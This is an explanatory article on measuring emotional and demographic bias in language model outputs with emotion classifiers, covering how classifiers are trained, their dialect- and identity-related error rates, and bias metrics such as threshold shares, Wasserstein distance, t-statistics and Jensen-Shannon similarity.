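# Measuring bias in language model outputs with emotion classifiers, and the classifiers' own demographic errors

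## What an emotion classifier measures and how it is used to look for bias

An emotion classifier is a trained model that assigns a text one or more emotion labels, such as anger or joy, usually with a score for each. Researchers have long run these classifiers on human writing, such as tweets and product reviews, and now also run them on the output of large language models to find out whether a model treats social groups differently. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait, such as age, religion or gender. Affective bias is a systematic difference in the emotions a model expresses about, attributes to or directs at different social groups. The survey *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues, 2022)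 gives the "angry black woman" stereotype as an example of the harm. A model can repeat that stereotype across thousands of stories without writing a sentence that anyone would flag as offensive, so researchers count how often each emotion appears across many outputs.

In a typical count, a researcher writes the prompt "Write a short story about a ___ woman who goes to the bank", fills the gap first with "Black" and then with "white", and collects 500 stories for each version. Suppose an emotion classifier labels 90 of the stories about Black women as angry (18%) and 60 of the stories about white women (12%). The researcher reports a difference of six percentage points. Because the prompts differ in only one word, that word explains the difference in labels, apart from chance. It is less certain that the word also changed how many stories express anger. The researcher wants to know the group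 contrast, meaning the difference between the two groups in prevalence (the true share of texts that express the emotion), but has measured only the difference in how often an imperfect classifier applied the label.

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) used an early form of this design. They gave the language model GPT-2 openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for", and generated 500 continuations for each group and each kind of opening. Their classifiers scored sentiment and social standing rather than emotion.

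Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, put twenty questions about depression, anxiety and stress to eight language models. Each question had one version with no personal details and five that presented the user as a man, a woman, young, old or a university student. They scored the emotion in the 2,880 answers with classifiers trained on tweets and Reddit comments. They compared mean scores, whereas the bank example compares shares of labels, but the logic is the same. The mean fear score was .615 for men and .616 for women, and it stayed between .608 and .628 across all six versions. It differed far more by condition, at .324 for depression and .974 for anxiety. An answer about anxiety has to mention anxiety, so a mean that close to the maximum suggests that the classifier responded to the topic, regardless of how calm the advice was. It also leaves very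 little room for group differences to show in the anxiety answers, which are a third of the total.

### How a classifier is made

Most emotion classifiers are made by having people label a few thousand texts or more, then training a general-purpose language model to imitate the labels. The best-known English dataset is from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) and contains 58,009 short Reddit comments. Three raters labeled each comment, and two more did so if the first three had no label in common. The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. They saw each comment without its author or thread, and ticked the emotions they thought the writer expressed, or "neutral" if they were not certain of any. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a later project on training emotion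 classifiers, lists this rather low agreement as one of the dataset's drawbacks.

Demszky and colleagues then discarded every label that only one rater had chosen. They set aside 10% of the remaining comments for testing and used 80% to train BERT, a language model that had already learned general English from a much larger body of text. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, adds an output layer with one score per emotion and adjusts the model to make the scores match the raters' labels.

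The meaning of a reported percentage depends on which list of emotions the classifier uses. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six basic emotions: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik's adds trust and anticipation. GoEmotions has 27, including annoyance, disapproval and remorse. When Demszky and colleagues grouped their 27 labels into Ekman's six, annoyance and disapproval both became anger. "I don't think she should have signed that" might therefore count as disapproval under the GoEmotions labels and anger under Ekman's, so a study that reports "the share of angry texts" without its label list has not fully defined what it measured. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, converted 48 emotion datasets to one format and had to reconcile 130 different original labels.

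Emotion classifiers produce two kinds of scores. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit discussion about social groups, includes scores from three off-the-shelf emotion classifiers. Two of them score each text on seven categories, and the seven scores add up to 1. The third, trained on GoEmotions, gives each emotion a separate score between 0 and 1, so a text can score high on several emotions or on none. When the scores must add up to 1, more sadness in a text can lower its anger score even if the angry part of the text has not changed. A difference in anger scores between two groups may therefore come from a difference in another category.

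The user turns a score into a label either by setting a threshold, above which an emotion counts as present, or by taking the emotion with the highest score. Klinger tunes a separate threshold for each label on texts held back from training. With a low threshold for anger, a classifier detects more of the angry texts but also labels more of the calm ones as angry.

### Counting the mistakes

Researchers measure how often a classifier is wrong by comparing its output with reference labels, human labels from authors or annotators that are treated as correct. The invented counts below describe 1,000 texts from one group.

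| | Classifier: angry | Classifier: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: angry | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Reference label: not angry | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of angry texts that the classifier labels angry (140 of 200, or 70%). The false positive rate is the share of texts without anger that it labels angry (80 of 800, or 10%). The classifier labels 22% of all texts angry, which is close to the true prevalence of 20% only because the 60 angry texts it misses offset most of the 80 false alarms. With the same two rates but a different prevalence, the errors might not offset each other as closely. An error gap is a difference between groups in either rate. Most audits relevant to this kind of measurement examine these gaps.

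Papers on classifiers more often report precision and F1. Precision is the share of texts labelled angry that are angry (here 140 of 220, or 64%). F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. Precision depends on how common the emotion is, so a figure measured on one set of texts does not apply to another in which anger is rarer.

The original GoEmotions model had an average F1 of .46, and a fine-tuned model in *Emo Pillars* reached .55 five years later. Demszky and colleagues report a precision of .36 and a recall of .66 for anger. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the classifier's labels to the reference labels, so the classifier labelled about 1.8 times as many comments angry as the reference labels did. For relief, with a precision of .50 and a recall of .09, it labelled fewer than one fifth as many. It made these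 errors on the same kind of Reddit comments it had trained on. Demszky and colleagues warn that the make-up of Reddit's users and of their rater pool probably affects both precision and recall.

### Whose emotion, and according to whom

"The emotion of a text" can mean what its author felt, what readers perceive in it, or what the text attributes to someone it describes, and these can differ. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked 1,101 people to submit social media posts with images and label the emotion they had expressed. Other people then tried to guess those labels for 1,440 of the posts. Individual readers agreed more with one another (average F1 of .57) than with the author (.47), so readers sometimes share an impression that is wrong about the author.

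Annotators also identify a writer's emotions slightly more accurately when they share the writer's demographics. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts labeled by their own writers. Annotators who matched the writer in age group, gender and race reached an F1 of .32 over 28 categories, compared with .28 for annotators who differed in at least two of these. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low.

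Nearly all the common training sets record perceived emotion, meaning what raters think the writer or speaker felt. GoEmotions raters, for example, guessed at the emotions of strangers. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a dataset in 28 languages, states that its labels record what most people think the speaker may have felt. *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which describes an entry to a competition on perceived emotion, adds that the task excludes both the speaker's true emotion and any emotion the text evokes in its reader. Other datasets label the reader's own reaction, and a classifier trained on one kind of label can predict the other poorly. On a set of news headlines, Klinger found that a model trained on the emotions of the people in the news achieved only 49% of the F1 of a model trained on readers' reactions when both predicted those reactions. When the task was to predict the emotions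 of the people in the news, the model trained on readers' reactions achieved 37% of the other model's F1.

A language model's output has no human author whose feeling a label could recover, so a label can only describe the emotion readers perceive or the emotion the text attributes to its characters. Classifiers easily mix these up. Suppose a bank story has the line "The clerk shouted at Denise, who waited quietly." The clerk is angry, Denise is calm, and the narrator is neutral. An ordinary classifier gives the whole line one anger score without attributing the anger to anyone. A set of stories in which Black women are often shouted at could therefore produce the same figures as a set in which they often shout, though the two would call for quite different conclusions. Klinger says users cannot take the output of his own general model as the emotion of a particular person.

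Some studies avoid the problem by asking language models directly what emotion a person feels. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) took written descriptions of a person in a scene, swapped the person's gender, and asked language models what that person felt. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four models to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender, showed them news headlines, and had them choose between options such as calm, neutral and angry. The models assigned more negative affect to Black than to White personas in 82 of the 84 comparisons that were statistically significant. AlDahoul and colleagues call this simulated affect and do not treat it as evidence that a model feels anything. The models chose the emotions themselves, so errors by a separate classifier cannot explain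 the result. But the result only covers which option a model picks when asked, and a model might still write about the same people in an even tone.

### Where the group enters

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes between the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. A similar division is useful here because the classifier's likely mistakes depend on the demographic group's role in the text.

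An emotion classifier's errors can vary with the writer's demographic group or with the dialect of the text. For example, "She been knew he was coming" in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) means "She had known for ages that he was coming" in General American English (GAE). Neither sentence is angry, but a classifier trained on little AAVE may give the first a higher anger score because it mistakes features of the dialect for signs of anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that, on the tweets it studied, one popular classifier had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on GAE and 60% on AAVE. Errors can also vary with the writer's gender when there is no difference in dialect, as the title of *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) indicates.

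If the group is instead the one written about, the classifier may react to the identity term, the word or name that signals the group. "The Muslim neighbour asked us to turn the music down" should get the same scores as the sentence with "Christian" in it. If it does not, the classifier is reacting to the term. Demszky and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing people's names and religion terms with placeholders in the training comments. However, they left in words for gender and ethnicity, and all of these words had already appeared in BERT's earlier training data. These errors are easy to mistake for findings. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* tested the validity of its emotion scores partly by checking whether talk about marginalised groups scored as more negative, as expected. A classifier that gave those groups' names a negative score would also pass that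 test.

When the prompt describes a user or persona, the output may contain no trace of the group. A model might tell an old man who asks about treatment, "Many people feel frightened before a first appointment, and that is normal." The classifier will make the same mistake on this sentence whoever asked the question, but groups can still end up with different numbers of mistakes because the answers differ in content. If the model mentions patients' fears more often to older users, and the classifier labels every mention of fear as fear, a difference in subject matter is measured as a difference in emotion. Persona prompts can also bring back the errors that identity terms trigger. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a GoEmotions classifier labels replies to hate speech that language models wrote under assigned personas, and a reply that begins "As a Muslim woman, I" contains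 an identity term.

### Emotion, sentiment, toxicity and regard

Studies of bias often use other scores in place of emotion scores or alongside them. Sentiment scores rate how negative or positive a text is overall. They cannot distinguish anger from fear or sadness, which are attached to very different stereotypes. Toxicity scores rate how rude, insulting or hateful a text is. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) connect toxicity scores with disparagement, the treatment of some groups as less worthy of respect, and point out that all such measures are proxies for bias.

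Regard is the social standing a text gives a group. Sheng and colleagues introduced it because sentiment missed cases they cared about. Two popular sentiment tools scored a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. A sentence about a person known for kindness who had died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. Human ratings of sentiment and regard correlated more strongly for text about how people saw someone (a rank correlation of .95) than for text about a job (.70).

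Emotion can differ from all three. "I am furious that the landlord turned her away for being Muslim" is an angry sentence with negative sentiment, but it insults nobody in the group and, if anything, takes her side. A model that wrote many such sentences would show a high share of anger in texts about Muslims. A researcher who took that share for hostility would mistake anger on their behalf for anger at them, even if the classifier had labelled every sentence correctly.

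## Choosing a classifier and turning its labels into a bias score

To compare the anger in two sets of stories, a researcher needs a tool that scores the texts, a rule for interpreting the scores, and a formula that turns the two sets of scores into one number. Many papers describe each of these in a sentence or two, although a different choice at any step can reverse the result.

### Word lists and the BOLD dataset

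The simplest instruments are word lists. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions, based on the judgements of crowd workers. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) reports the share of a text's words that belong to categories such as anger, anxiety and sadness. Anyone can trace a score to the words that produced it, and names and words for groups do not directly affect the score if the list leaves them out. But word lists ignore context. "There is no reason to be afraid of the dentist" contains a fear word, although the sentence is meant to calm. Chatbots write many such sentences, so a word list may give the most reassuring answers the highest fear scores.

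Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used word-level emotion scores in *BOLD*, then the largest dataset for testing bias in open-ended English text generation. Its 23,679 prompts are the first few words of Wikipedia sentences, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and cover 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. The researchers took real sentences because handpicked prompts can misrepresent how a model behaves with ordinary text. For gender they used only sentences about actors, so that differences between professions would not be mistaken for differences between men and women. They had GPT-2, BERT and CTRL complete the prompts, and compared the results with the original Wikipedia sentences. CTRL takes a code for the style of writing, and they ran it in the styles of Wikipedia, Reddit opinions and Reddit "shower thoughts". Before scoring,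 they replaced names with "Person" and group terms with "XYZ".

The emotion scores started from psychologists' ratings of single words for joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. These ratings covered too few words, so a neural network predicted values for the rest from data on how each word is used. To score a whole text, Dhamala and colleagues left out words such as pronouns and prepositions and took a weighted average of the remaining values *w*:

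text score = Σ sgn(w) · w² / Σ |w|

Here sgn(w) is 1 for a positive value and −1 for a negative one. Suppose five words have anger values of 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Their plain average is 0.16, but the formula gives 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63, which is close to the value of the strongest word. This keeps neutral words from diluting an angry one, but it also means that a single bad prediction by the network can largely determine a sentence's score.

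The table shows some of the resulting differences in percentage points. A positive number means more texts with that emotion for men than for women, or for Christianity than for Islam.

| Source of text | Anger, men − women | Fear, men − women | Anger, Christianity − Islam | Fear, Christianity − Islam | Joy, Christianity − Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.17 | 1.93 | −0.76 | 0.42 | 7.00 |
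| BERT | 2.18 | 2.00 | 0.17 | −0.75 | −2.61 |
| GPT-2 | 1.17 | 1.00 | −1.67 | −2.66 | 5.16 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 1.40 | 1.77 | −0.66 | −3.16 | 1.99 |
| CTRL, opinions | 2.35 | 4.16 | −2.45 | −4.64 | 6.33 |
| CTRL, thoughts | 1.54 | 2.78 | −4.55 | −6.16 | 5.42 |

Texts about men scored as angry and fearful more often in every row, and the same holds for sadness and disgust. But GPT-2's difference for anger equals Wikipedia's and its difference for fear is smaller, so GPT-2 did not widen the gap already present in the human sentences for either emotion. For religion, Dhamala and colleagues conclude that the emotion scores suggest a negative bias towards Islam. The results for GPT-2 and all three versions of CTRL fit that conclusion, but BERT's fit it less well, with slightly more anger and clearly less joy for Christianity than for Islam. The dataset has only 639 prompts for seven religions,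 so a difference of 0.17 points amounts to about one text.

A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the labels mean. About 95% of the texts in each racial group counted as expressing joy, as did 85% of the texts that began with a prompt about fascism. Yet the team's sentiment tool rated 77% of the texts about actors as neutral. Few readers would find joy in 95% of encyclopedia-style sentences. Dhamala and colleagues state the thresholds they used for sentiment and gender, but not for the emotion scores. A cut-off barely above neutral might explain the high rates of joy.

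*BOLD* used crowd workers to check some of its tools. The rank correlation with human labels was .52 for the sentiment scores (1,960 texts), .58 for the toxicity scores (152 texts), and .92 for the best score of whether a text sounds male or female (1,020 texts). *BOLD* did not check the emotion scores this way, so it gives no error rate for the tool behind the differences in the table.

### Classifiers trained on tweets and Reddit comments

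Most newer studies use fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model, such as BERT, that converts a whole text into numbers for a classifier to use. It can learn that "no reason to be afraid" differs from "afraid" if its training texts contain enough such phrases.

SpanEmo, one popular classifier of this type, scores eleven emotions, including optimism and pessimism, and was trained on tweets from a 2018 research competition. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives its micro-F1 on the competition dataset as .713. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all the emotions before calculating F1, so common emotions influence it most. A respectable overall score can hide large errors for one group, and SpanEmo is the classifier with the 60% false positive rate for anger on AAVE tweets. Another common choice, Emotion English DistilRoBERTa,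 assigns one of Ekman's six emotions or "neutral". It was trained on tweets, Reddit comments, students' reports of emotional experiences and television dialogue. For models trained on GoEmotions, the training texts are all Reddit comments.

None of this material looks much like a chatbot's answer, which may acknowledge a worry, give four paragraphs of advice and finish with encouragement. The classifier gives the whole answer a single set of scores. BERT also reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the user has to split longer answers or cut off the end, which may remove the encouragement.

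In *AI with Emotions*, Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) told nine language models to answer ten questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?", while playing a character in one of twelve emotional states. The states were evenly spaced around a circle with two axes, one running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepy to activated. They ran a GoEmotions classifier on the answers, placed its labels on the same circle, and measured how closely the direction of the detected emotion matched the direction of the assigned one. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and −1 means the detected emotion is the opposite of the assigned one. They did not compare social groups.

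GPT-4's answers averaged .54 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's .15. The classifier alone reached .68 on Reddit comments with human labels. Even a model that acted every emotion perfectly might therefore score well below 1, and a low score can mean either that the model wrote the wrong emotion or that the classifier missed the right one. Ishikawa and Yoshino say they cannot tell which problem limits their results more. A researcher who compares groups faces the same uncertainty, and the classifier may also miss more for one group than for the other. The circle also showed that few GoEmotions categories describe sleepy or low-energy states, so almost no label fits a flat, tired answer. This may be because people in such states seldom post on Reddit.

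One remedy is to change the texts rather than the classifier. He et al. asked their language models to write tweets, which brought the output closer to the text SpanEmo was trained on. This works when the research question allows it. Researchers studying medical advice, for example, could not ask for it as tweets and still claim to describe what patients read.

Some direct evidence, though on toxicity rather than emotion, suggests that it matters how far a classifier's training text is from the text it scores. Dhamala and colleagues found very few toxic texts in any group, and suggest that their toxicity classifier, trained on social media, may have suited their texts poorly. It missed about a third of the texts that human raters called toxic. An emotion classifier with a similar weakness would give every group low anger scores, which could look like fairness.

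### From scores to a difference between groups

Researchers should choose labels based on the stereotype they are studying. A study of the "angry black woman" stereotype, for example, needs an anger label that isn't also applied to mild disagreement. Testing every available label makes false positives more likely. Eleven emotions and two pairs of groups make 22 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about one of them will look significant even if no groups differ.

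The next decision is how to use the scores. In this invented example, a classifier scores five texts from each of two groups for anger.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The most common bias score is the difference in shares:

D(τ) = A(τ) − B(τ)

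A(τ) and B(τ) are the shares of each group's texts that score above the threshold τ. The two groups have the same mean score. With a threshold of 0.5, two of A's five texts count as angry and none of B's do, so A's share is 40 percentage points higher. With a threshold of 0.3, two of A's texts and all five of B's count, so B's share is 60 points higher.

Which of these is right depends on what a score of 0.4 means. SpanEmo's scores, for example, measure confidence that an emotion is present, not how strong it is. B's texts may be mildly angry, or they may be calm but hard for the classifier to label. A mean can be the same for five uncertain cases as for two clear ones plus three texts with hardly any anger. People can at least check a share by reading the texts above the threshold, but the threshold also affects the false positive and false negative rates, and therefore how far the share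 is from the true prevalence.

A difference in shares also has a margin of error that is easy to understand. For the six-point difference in the bank example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. The interval accounts for chance variation in the stories the model wrote, but not for the classifier's mistakes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, wanted a score that does not depend on one threshold. They measured sentiment rather than emotion, but the method works for any score between 0 and 1. It takes the absolute difference in shares at every possible threshold and averages the results, which gives the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores:

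W = ∫₀¹ |A(τ) − B(τ)| dτ

For two groups of the same size, a researcher can calculate the distance W by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order, and averaging the gaps. In the example, the gaps are 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.35, so W is 0.30. This difference does not appear in the means. W has no sign, so it cannot show which group's texts are angrier. It is also almost always above zero, since even two random samples from the same model differ a little. A researcher can estimate that background level by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating W each time.

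Huang and colleagues asked GPT-2 to continue "My friend is a/an ___, and we..." a thousand times for a baker and a thousand times for an accountant. Continuations for the baker were more positive, with a distance of 0.13 between the two sets of scores. For their main experiments, they trained their own models and wrote ten sentence openings for each of three attributes, filling them with ten countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names. They calculated one average by comparing every pair of values within the same opening, such as baker with accountant, and another by comparing each group's scores with those of all groups pooled together.

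Huang and colleagues also took more care over measuring sentiment than most later studies did. Because a trained sentiment classifier may itself be biased, they used three tools: Google's commercial classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model, and a simple counter of positive and negative opinion words. On a standard set of sentences, the counter was right only 69.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for BERT, but it ignores names and countries and so cannot have learned a bias against them. On 100 generated sentences, the rank correlation with human ratings was .75 for Google's tool, .79 for BERT and .67 for the counter. They then recalculated the bias score from human ratings. For sentences about a designer and an accountant, it fell from 0.333 to 0.056 after they had retrained the language model to reduce bias. The sample was small, at 50 sentences for each opening, but this checks the reported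 bias score directly, while classifier accuracy is only one of the things that score depends on.

Some studies report a test statistic as the bias score. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, compared climate messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote for men, for women and for four age groups. Within each theme, such as patriotism or the economy, the score for an emotion is a t-statistic:

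t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / number of A + variance of B / number of B)

Islam interprets a large t-value as a stronger difference in the use of the emotion, but t also grows with the number of texts. Suppose mean anger is 0.18 for men and 0.15 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. With 100 messages per group, t is about 1.1, and with 1,000 it is about 3.4, even though the difference between the groups is the same. T-values from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable as amounts of bias. Reporting the difference in means with its confidence interval avoids this problem.

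### Comparing whole emotion profiles

The scores so far concern one emotion at a time. A researcher may instead want to know how similar two groups' whole emotional profiles are, from anger to trust. The usual tool is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It needs two lists of shares, P and Q, that each add up to 1, and their midpoint M = (P + Q) / 2:

distance = √( ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ) )

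One minus this distance is a similarity score, where 1 means identical profiles. For the bank stories, with two categories, angry and not angry, P is (0.18, 0.82), Q is (0.12, 0.88) and M is (0.15, 0.85). The two sums are about 0.0048 and 0.0054, and half their total is 0.0051. The square root of that is the distance, about 0.07, so the similarity is about 0.93.

That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. It would be the same if the groups swapped places, or if the six-point difference were in sadness instead of anger. It also depends on technical choices that papers do not always state. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the similarity is 0.94, and without the square root it is above 0.99.

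To find out whose emotions language models express on divisive political topics, He and colleagues compared generated tweets with human ones. They gathered millions of tweets by Americans about COVID-19 and about abortion around the time the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and classed users as liberal or conservative by the news sites they linked to. They then had 36 language models write 2,000 tweets on each of many narrower topics, such as mask mandates, in response to ten differently worded prompts. They scored the human and generated tweets with SpanEmo, calculated how similar the emotions were on each topic, and averaged the results across topics. For reference, they used the similarity between the liberals' and conservatives' own tweets.

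Nearly all the models had emotional profiles that were further from both political camps than the camps were from each other. On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives by a statistically significant margin. On abortion, there was no significant lean. He and colleagues then told the models to write as a liberal or as a conservative. On COVID-19, eight of the twelve models trained to follow instructions moved closer to the group they were imitating, but almost all still fell short of the similarity between the two camps, and all twelve kept their liberal lean.

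On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model expressed much less anger and disgust than either liberals or conservatives and much more optimism, which mainly explains their distance from both groups on that topic. Some of the measured distance could also come from style. Liberals and conservatives on Twitter share slang, sarcasm and a habit of arguing with strangers, all of which can affect an emotion classifier, and a model's imitation of a tweet may have none of them.

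He and colleagues accept that SpanEmo makes mistakes, but argue that they matter less here because the same classifier scores both sets of tweets and the study looks only at differences. This argument is sound if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes equally often on both sets, but they give no evidence that it does. Their accuracy figures, the .713 above and an average of over 90% on a sample of the abortion tweets, all come from human tweets. The second figure could also be high even if the classifier misses rare emotions. If only 5% of tweets express surprise, a classifier that never detects surprise is 95% accurate on that emotion.

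The similarity score also assumes that Plutchik's wheel of emotions correctly shows how close emotions are to each other. He and colleagues weighted the profiles by closeness on this wheel so that confusing joy with love would count for less than confusing joy with anger. The wheel gives joy and love a closeness of 0.875, but it also places anger closer to optimism (0.625) than to pessimism (0.375) and gives anger and fear a closeness of 0. A reader who disagrees with the wheel has reason to disagree with the scores, so a study that uses such weights should also report the result without them.

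### When tools disagree about the same text

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how much such choices affect conclusions about bias. They had GPT-2 complete the *BOLD* prompts about men and women and scored the completions for toxicity, sentiment and regard, but did not test emotion classifiers. Their bias score was the mean score for women divided by the mean score for men, so 1 means no difference.

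The toxicity ratio was 1.07, close to equal, with completions of ten tokens and 1.43 with fifty, so the longer texts about women scored as 43% more toxic. Regard for women also fell as the texts grew longer, but much more slowly. The sentiment ratio hardly changed, and at almost every length it showed no marked difference between women and men. From the same texts, a researcher using toxicity would have reported bias that grows with length, while one using sentiment would have reported almost none.

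Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the three tools measure different things. Scores for separate emotions can differ for the same reason. In *BOLD*, texts about African Americans had negative sentiment more often than texts about European Americans and scored as angry slightly more often (6.8% against 6.3%), but scored as sad and fearful slightly less often. Reporting only sadness would have made European Americans appear worse off.

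Two tools that claim to measure the same thing can point in opposite directions. Akyürek and colleagues scored GPT-3's completions of *BOLD* prompts with two widely used toxicity tools. Detoxify gave a ratio of 1.83 and Perspective API gave 0.85. On a different set of prompts the same tools roughly agreed, at 1.22 and 1.30, so tools that agree on one kind of text may disagree on another. Two sentiment tools also fell on opposite sides of 1 for GPT-2, at 1.03 and 0.94. The paper describes the second as a sentiment classifier but links to a model trained to answer questions, which may not measure sentiment at all, and this may explain the disagreement. Testing a downloaded classifier on a few obviously happy and angry sentences would usually reveal this kind of mistake.

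The results also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Ten-token completions were more toxic for women at a temperature of 1.0 and more toxic for men at 0.6. The results also changed with the number of completions counted. When Akyürek and colleagues kept only the most toxic of twenty completions for each prompt, the ratio of Hispanic and Latino to European Americans was 1.32, but it was 1.05 when they kept the ten most toxic.

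Ratios make some of these swings look larger than they are. If 0.2% of one group's texts are toxic and 0.1% of another's, the ratio is 2 but the difference is 0.1 percentage points. The toxicity of texts about Sikhism was 18 times that of texts about Hinduism at ten tokens and 3.8 times at forty. *BOLD* has only twelve prompts about Hinduism, so the denominator of that ratio is both tiny and uncertain. The same would happen with a rare emotion such as disgust. It is safer to report the difference in percentage points alongside the two shares.

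Akyürek and colleagues recommend a table that reports the bias score for several prompt sets, tools and generation settings, along with human ratings for a sample of the texts. For an emotion study, this could mean two classifiers with different training data and two or three thresholds. The researcher should choose the main combination before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily find a reason to prefer the row with the largest difference.

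### A 2019 regard classifier in a 2026 study

Researchers often keep using a classifier, such as the regard classifier, long after the models it first measured have fallen out of use. Sheng and colleagues trained the original regard classifier on 212 short sentences written by language models of the time. Three annotators had labelled each sentence, and "XYZ" replaced the group's name in the training text. Another 60 sentences were used for development and 30 for the final test, of which only nine expressed negative regard. The classifier was right on almost 80% of the test sentences, but with so few, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

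Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, used a regard classifier trained on the 2019 study's data to score over 24,000 answers from two much newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The scores again measure regard, not emotion. They tested whether a model responds differently to users who state their identity and users who only signal it through dialect. Some prompts began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in AAVE or Singaporean English. The task was always to answer a *BOLD* prompt in one sentence.

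The bias score was the classifier's probability of negative regard for the answer, minus its probability for the original Wikipedia sentence. The subtraction helps when comparing topics, because some Wikipedia sentences describe crimes or wars and any accurate completion will be negative. It makes little difference when comparing users, because they all received the same prompts and the Wikipedia score cancels out.

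The score was 0.005 lower when users said they were Black than when they said they were white, and 0.006 higher when the instruction was in AAVE than when it was in Standard American English. For Singaporean users, the score was 0.008 lower with a stated identity and 0.016 higher with dialect. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity makes the models' answers more guarded, whereas using dialect makes them blunter and more negative.

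With so many answers, differences of about one percentage point can be statistically significant, but they mean little unless the classifier is extremely consistent. If a model answers an instruction written in AAVE a little more casually, and the classifier rates casual wording as slightly more negative, the same differences could appear even if the answers portray people no differently. Dhamala and colleagues had restricted the regard classifier to gender and two racial groups because its training data covered so few groups. Haq and Saldías also applied theirs to answers about religion and politics. They checked their refusal detector by hand on 504 answers and found almost no errors. For regard, they acknowledge that the classifier may miss nuances of dialect and that human ratings would strengthen their claims.

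## How unequal error rates create or hide a difference between groups

Apart from chance, the difference a classifier measures between two groups depends on, within each group, the classifier's true positive rate, its false positive rate and the prevalence of the emotion.

### The share a classifier reports

Let *t* be the true positive rate, *f* the false positive rate and π the prevalence of anger in a group. The classifier correctly labels a share *t*π of the group's texts as angry and wrongly labels a share *f*(1 − π). The share it reports, *r*, is the sum of the two:

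r = tπ + f(1 − π) = f + (t − f)π

In the earlier invented table of 1,000 texts, *t* was 70%, *f* was 10% and π was 20%, so the classifier labels 10% + 60% × 20% = 22% of the texts as angry. In the second form of the formula, *f* is the share it would report if no text were angry, and each percentage point of real anger adds only *t* − *f* points, here 0.6.

*Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) used these equations for tasks such as counting the news articles about terrorism each month. The reported share is correct at only one prevalence, f / (1 − t + f), which is 25% in the example. The classifier overcounts positives below that prevalence and undercounts them above it. Forman trained a text classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. It reached an F1 of almost .90, but its counts were wrong whenever the share of positives differed from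 the training set's 50%, and more training data did not eliminate the error.

The same formula applies when a language model grades another model's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates it with a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This grader overestimates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underestimates the accuracy of any model that is right more often.

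### Equal errors shrink real differences

When the classifier has the same error rates for both groups, *f* drops out of the subtraction:

r₁ − r₂ = (t − f)(π₁ − π₂)

Researchers call this attenuation. Suppose the classifier in the bank example has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sets of stories. The reported shares of angry stories, 18% and 12%, then correspond to true shares of 13.3% and 3.3%. The classifier's errors shrink the difference between the groups from ten percentage points to six, and the ratio from 4 to 1.5.

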